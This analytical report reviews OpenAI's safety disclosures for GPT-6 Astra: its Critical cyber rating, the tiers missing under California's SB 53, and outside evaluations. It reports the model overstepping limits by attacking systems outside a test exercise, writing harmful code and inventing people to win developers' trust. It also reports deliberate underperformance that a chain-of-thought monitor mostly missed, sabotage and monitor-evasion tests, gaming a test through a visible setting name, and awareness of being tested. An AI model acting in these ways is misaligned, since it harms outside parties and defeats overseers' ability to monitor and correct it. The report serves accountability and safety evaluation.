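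OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system without hints. After 29 hours, it had broken out of a browser build that turned out to lack some of the public version's protections. Adapting the attack to the public version took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, and that neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category.

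OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and its published evidence included two, both attacked in its own laboratory. OpenAI could have cited this gap to justify the lower High rating, but it chose the higher rating, which required it to do more.

OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for its warning, since a Critical rating signals to customers that a model is very capable. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that between the two notices OpenAI urged California to require companies to monitor models during development. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could form a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he acknowledged that they might also be necessary. However, OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had delayed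 its research at great cost. That makes its warning more credible, although outsiders have only OpenAI's word for the cost.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to satisfy SB 53, the California law that obliges large developers to follow their own published frameworks. The document covers four categories of risk and describes tiers from 1 to 3 for measuring them. On 14 September Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, which had already accused OpenAI of breaking its rules over GPT-5.3-Codex, could find no tiers in the reports on GPT-5.6, its preview version or Astra. The group alleges at least three violations of the law.

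Astra's card does lack tiers. By 20 October OpenAI had listed three sets of revisions to it, and none added any. But a reader can work out two of the four by comparing the framework with the card:

| Category | Tiers in the framework | What the Astra card gives | Tier a reader could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 1 to 3 | Critical | 3, because the definitions nearly match |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 1 to 3 | High, for biological and chemical weapons | 2, for the same reason |
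| Loss of control | 1 to 3, mostly "exploratory" | Many test results, but no overall rating | None |
| Harmful manipulation | None defined | No overall rating | None |

Forlini goes too far in writing that OpenAI committed to assigning each new model a tier in all four categories. The framework has no tiers for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can handle better by monitoring use after release. Forlini also goes too far in writing that the cards have no sections corresponding to the categories, since Astra's card has long sections on hacking and biology.

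OpenAI's wording on publication is looser than the accusation suggests. The company wrote that it reviews the tiers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable and documents the results in a "Safety and Security Model Report". It added: "We also publish details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting". It did not explicitly promise to publish a tier. The word "also" suggests that the model report and the system card are separate documents, so OpenAI may have assigned tiers in a report available to the European AI Office but not to the public.

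That reading helps OpenAI less with SB 53's separate requirement to publish a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. This requirement covers loss of control. OpenAI could argue that dozens of test results on Astra's behaviour amount to such a summary. Critics could reply that the results should include what the company concluded from the tests.

For loss of control, that conclusion is far from obvious. A Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests. A Tier 2 model works at about the level of a human expert and can reliably escape several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read the chain of thought caught it less than 11% of the time, compared with almost 100% for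 GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such deception reliably.

These results support tier 2, but others support tier 1. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage company systems in a simulation, a specialised monitor that could also see its actions caught almost all of the sabotage. Astra also failed to hide long mathematical reasoning from a similar monitor. In most of these tests, it was following an instruction to deceive. OpenAI's staff could reasonably have chosen either tier, so readers needed to know which one they chose and why. OpenAI also wrote that it would not let monitoring get worse "beyond a limit", but did not specify the limit.

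OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53 and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI (2026) had used the same phrase when it announced the governance framework in May, so the position predates the complaint. The reply explains why the card follows the Preparedness Framework's categories, but it doesn't explain the missing conclusion on loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category. It has only a narrower one for AI that improves itself, in which OpenAI placed Astra below High.

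### What reached the launch summary

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, makes seven points in about a page and a half. Most are favourable, but the fifth is that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to. Someone who read only this summary would have learned of this weakness.

The same reader would not have learned of the UK AI Security Institute's findings. In the third point, OpenAI wrote that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". The institute had tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts (12%). In some cases it wrote harmful code for a public software project and invented people to win the developers' trust. When the instructions ruled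 out internet access more clearly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 attempts.

OpenAI included these figures in the body of the card, along with the institute's caution that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and might behave better in reality. The card did not compare Astra with older models on this test. The AI Security Institute reported on 28 September that Astra made such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. However, OpenAI's claim about scope was true of its own tests, in which Astra never attacked forbidden systems placed beside a difficult task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 55% of the time.

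OpenAI evidently takes the problem seriously. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) reports that the company scrapped the release of a newer Astra model at the end of September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorization.

OpenAI's summary of Astra's alignment has probably changed since the launch. The version in the card has a sentence about the limits of the alignment tests, including Astra's awareness that someone may be testing it. The overview of 3 September has no such sentence, so OpenAI most likely added it with the other caveats on 9 September. A reader without a copy of the earlier text would assume the sentence had always been there.

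The card explains dropped tests better than most cards do. OpenAI retired two biology tests but reported their results one last time and gave its reasons for retiring them. In one of the tests, some versions of the model had worked out how many answers were correct from the name of a setting that the testers had left visible. For most of the biology tests, OpenAI also published the score that would have counted as worrying and explained how it had chosen that score, which addresses one of the main complaints about the 2025 reports.

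### What the testers had time for before launch

OpenAI kept its promise to bring in outside testers, but some had very little time. Apollo Research had three days, and it had fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read for only two of them. In 41% of samples at one setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the test was so short and Astra showed so much awareness of being tested. The UK institute ran out of time to test how easily people could monitor Astra when it worked as an agent, which is how customers would use it for long tasks.

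OpenAI printed these limitations under the testers' names, so readers know how far to rely on the findings. But the card doesn't give start and end dates for the tests, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI could have allowed more time for them in the 27 days between its first notice and the launch.

### The UK institute's test in December

On 1 December the AI Security Institute published a test that bore directly on the Critical rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks by Astra and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute designed with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. According to Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026), experts spent five months building the network, which belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research.

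Most hacking exercises contain an attack route that the designers planted. Zero Energy had none, so a model had to find weaknesses that the designers did not know about.

| Model | Completed runs | Runs in which it took the network |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Number not given in the announcement | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 |

An unrelated fault stopped Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small and weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

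These results are unlikely to be luck, since a model with a 76% chance of success on each run would win eleven times in a row only about 5% of the time. But all the runs were against the same network, so although they show that Astra can reliably defeat that network, they don't show how many others it could defeat.

Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so it measured what they can do and not what a customer could get them to do.
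- Nobody was defending the network. A real security team might have noticed an intruder during the five hours or more that an attack took.
- A mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports.

The mistake weakens the result, but probably not by much if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, because it still failed every time.

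The test supports Astra's Critical rating. It fits the second half of OpenAI's definition, which covers carrying out a new attack from start to finish on a well-protected target, while OpenAI's browser and operating-system tests fit the first half. Together, the tests make a much better case for the rating than OpenAI had in September. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their defences now. Astra had been on sale for 89 days by then, so this advice would have come very late without OpenAI's own notice in August.

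### Check by check

| Check | What OpenAI published in time | What was missing | What took an outsider to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right model | Results under Astra's name on launch day | Proof that customers reach the tested version | The same proof, which nobody has published |
| Timing | A warning 27 days ahead; the full card at launch | The start of internal use; the dates of outside tests | When staff first saw signs of the ability |
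| Threshold | One definition of Critical throughout | A conclusion on loss of control; the limit for monitoring | That Astra could take a well-protected network unaided, from the UK institute in December |
| Emphasis | The decline in monitorability, in the summary | The attacks outside the exercise, in the summary | That Astra made them more often than older models, from the UK institute in September |
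| Safeguards | A public summary of an internal report | The full report | Whether the safeguards are strong enough |

The last row has the weakest outside evidence, and it determines whether releasing a Critical model was safe. The December test provides no evidence for this row because the institute ran it with the safeguards off. OpenAI reported that four private groups had looked for ways around the safeguards and found none that met its criteria for a serious one, but it did not name the groups in that passage or say how long they had. SecureBio tested the biology safeguards and found that they refused 83% of the requests they should have refused, up from 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI based its decision to release Astra on a fuller internal report, which it withheld partly because the details could help attackers.
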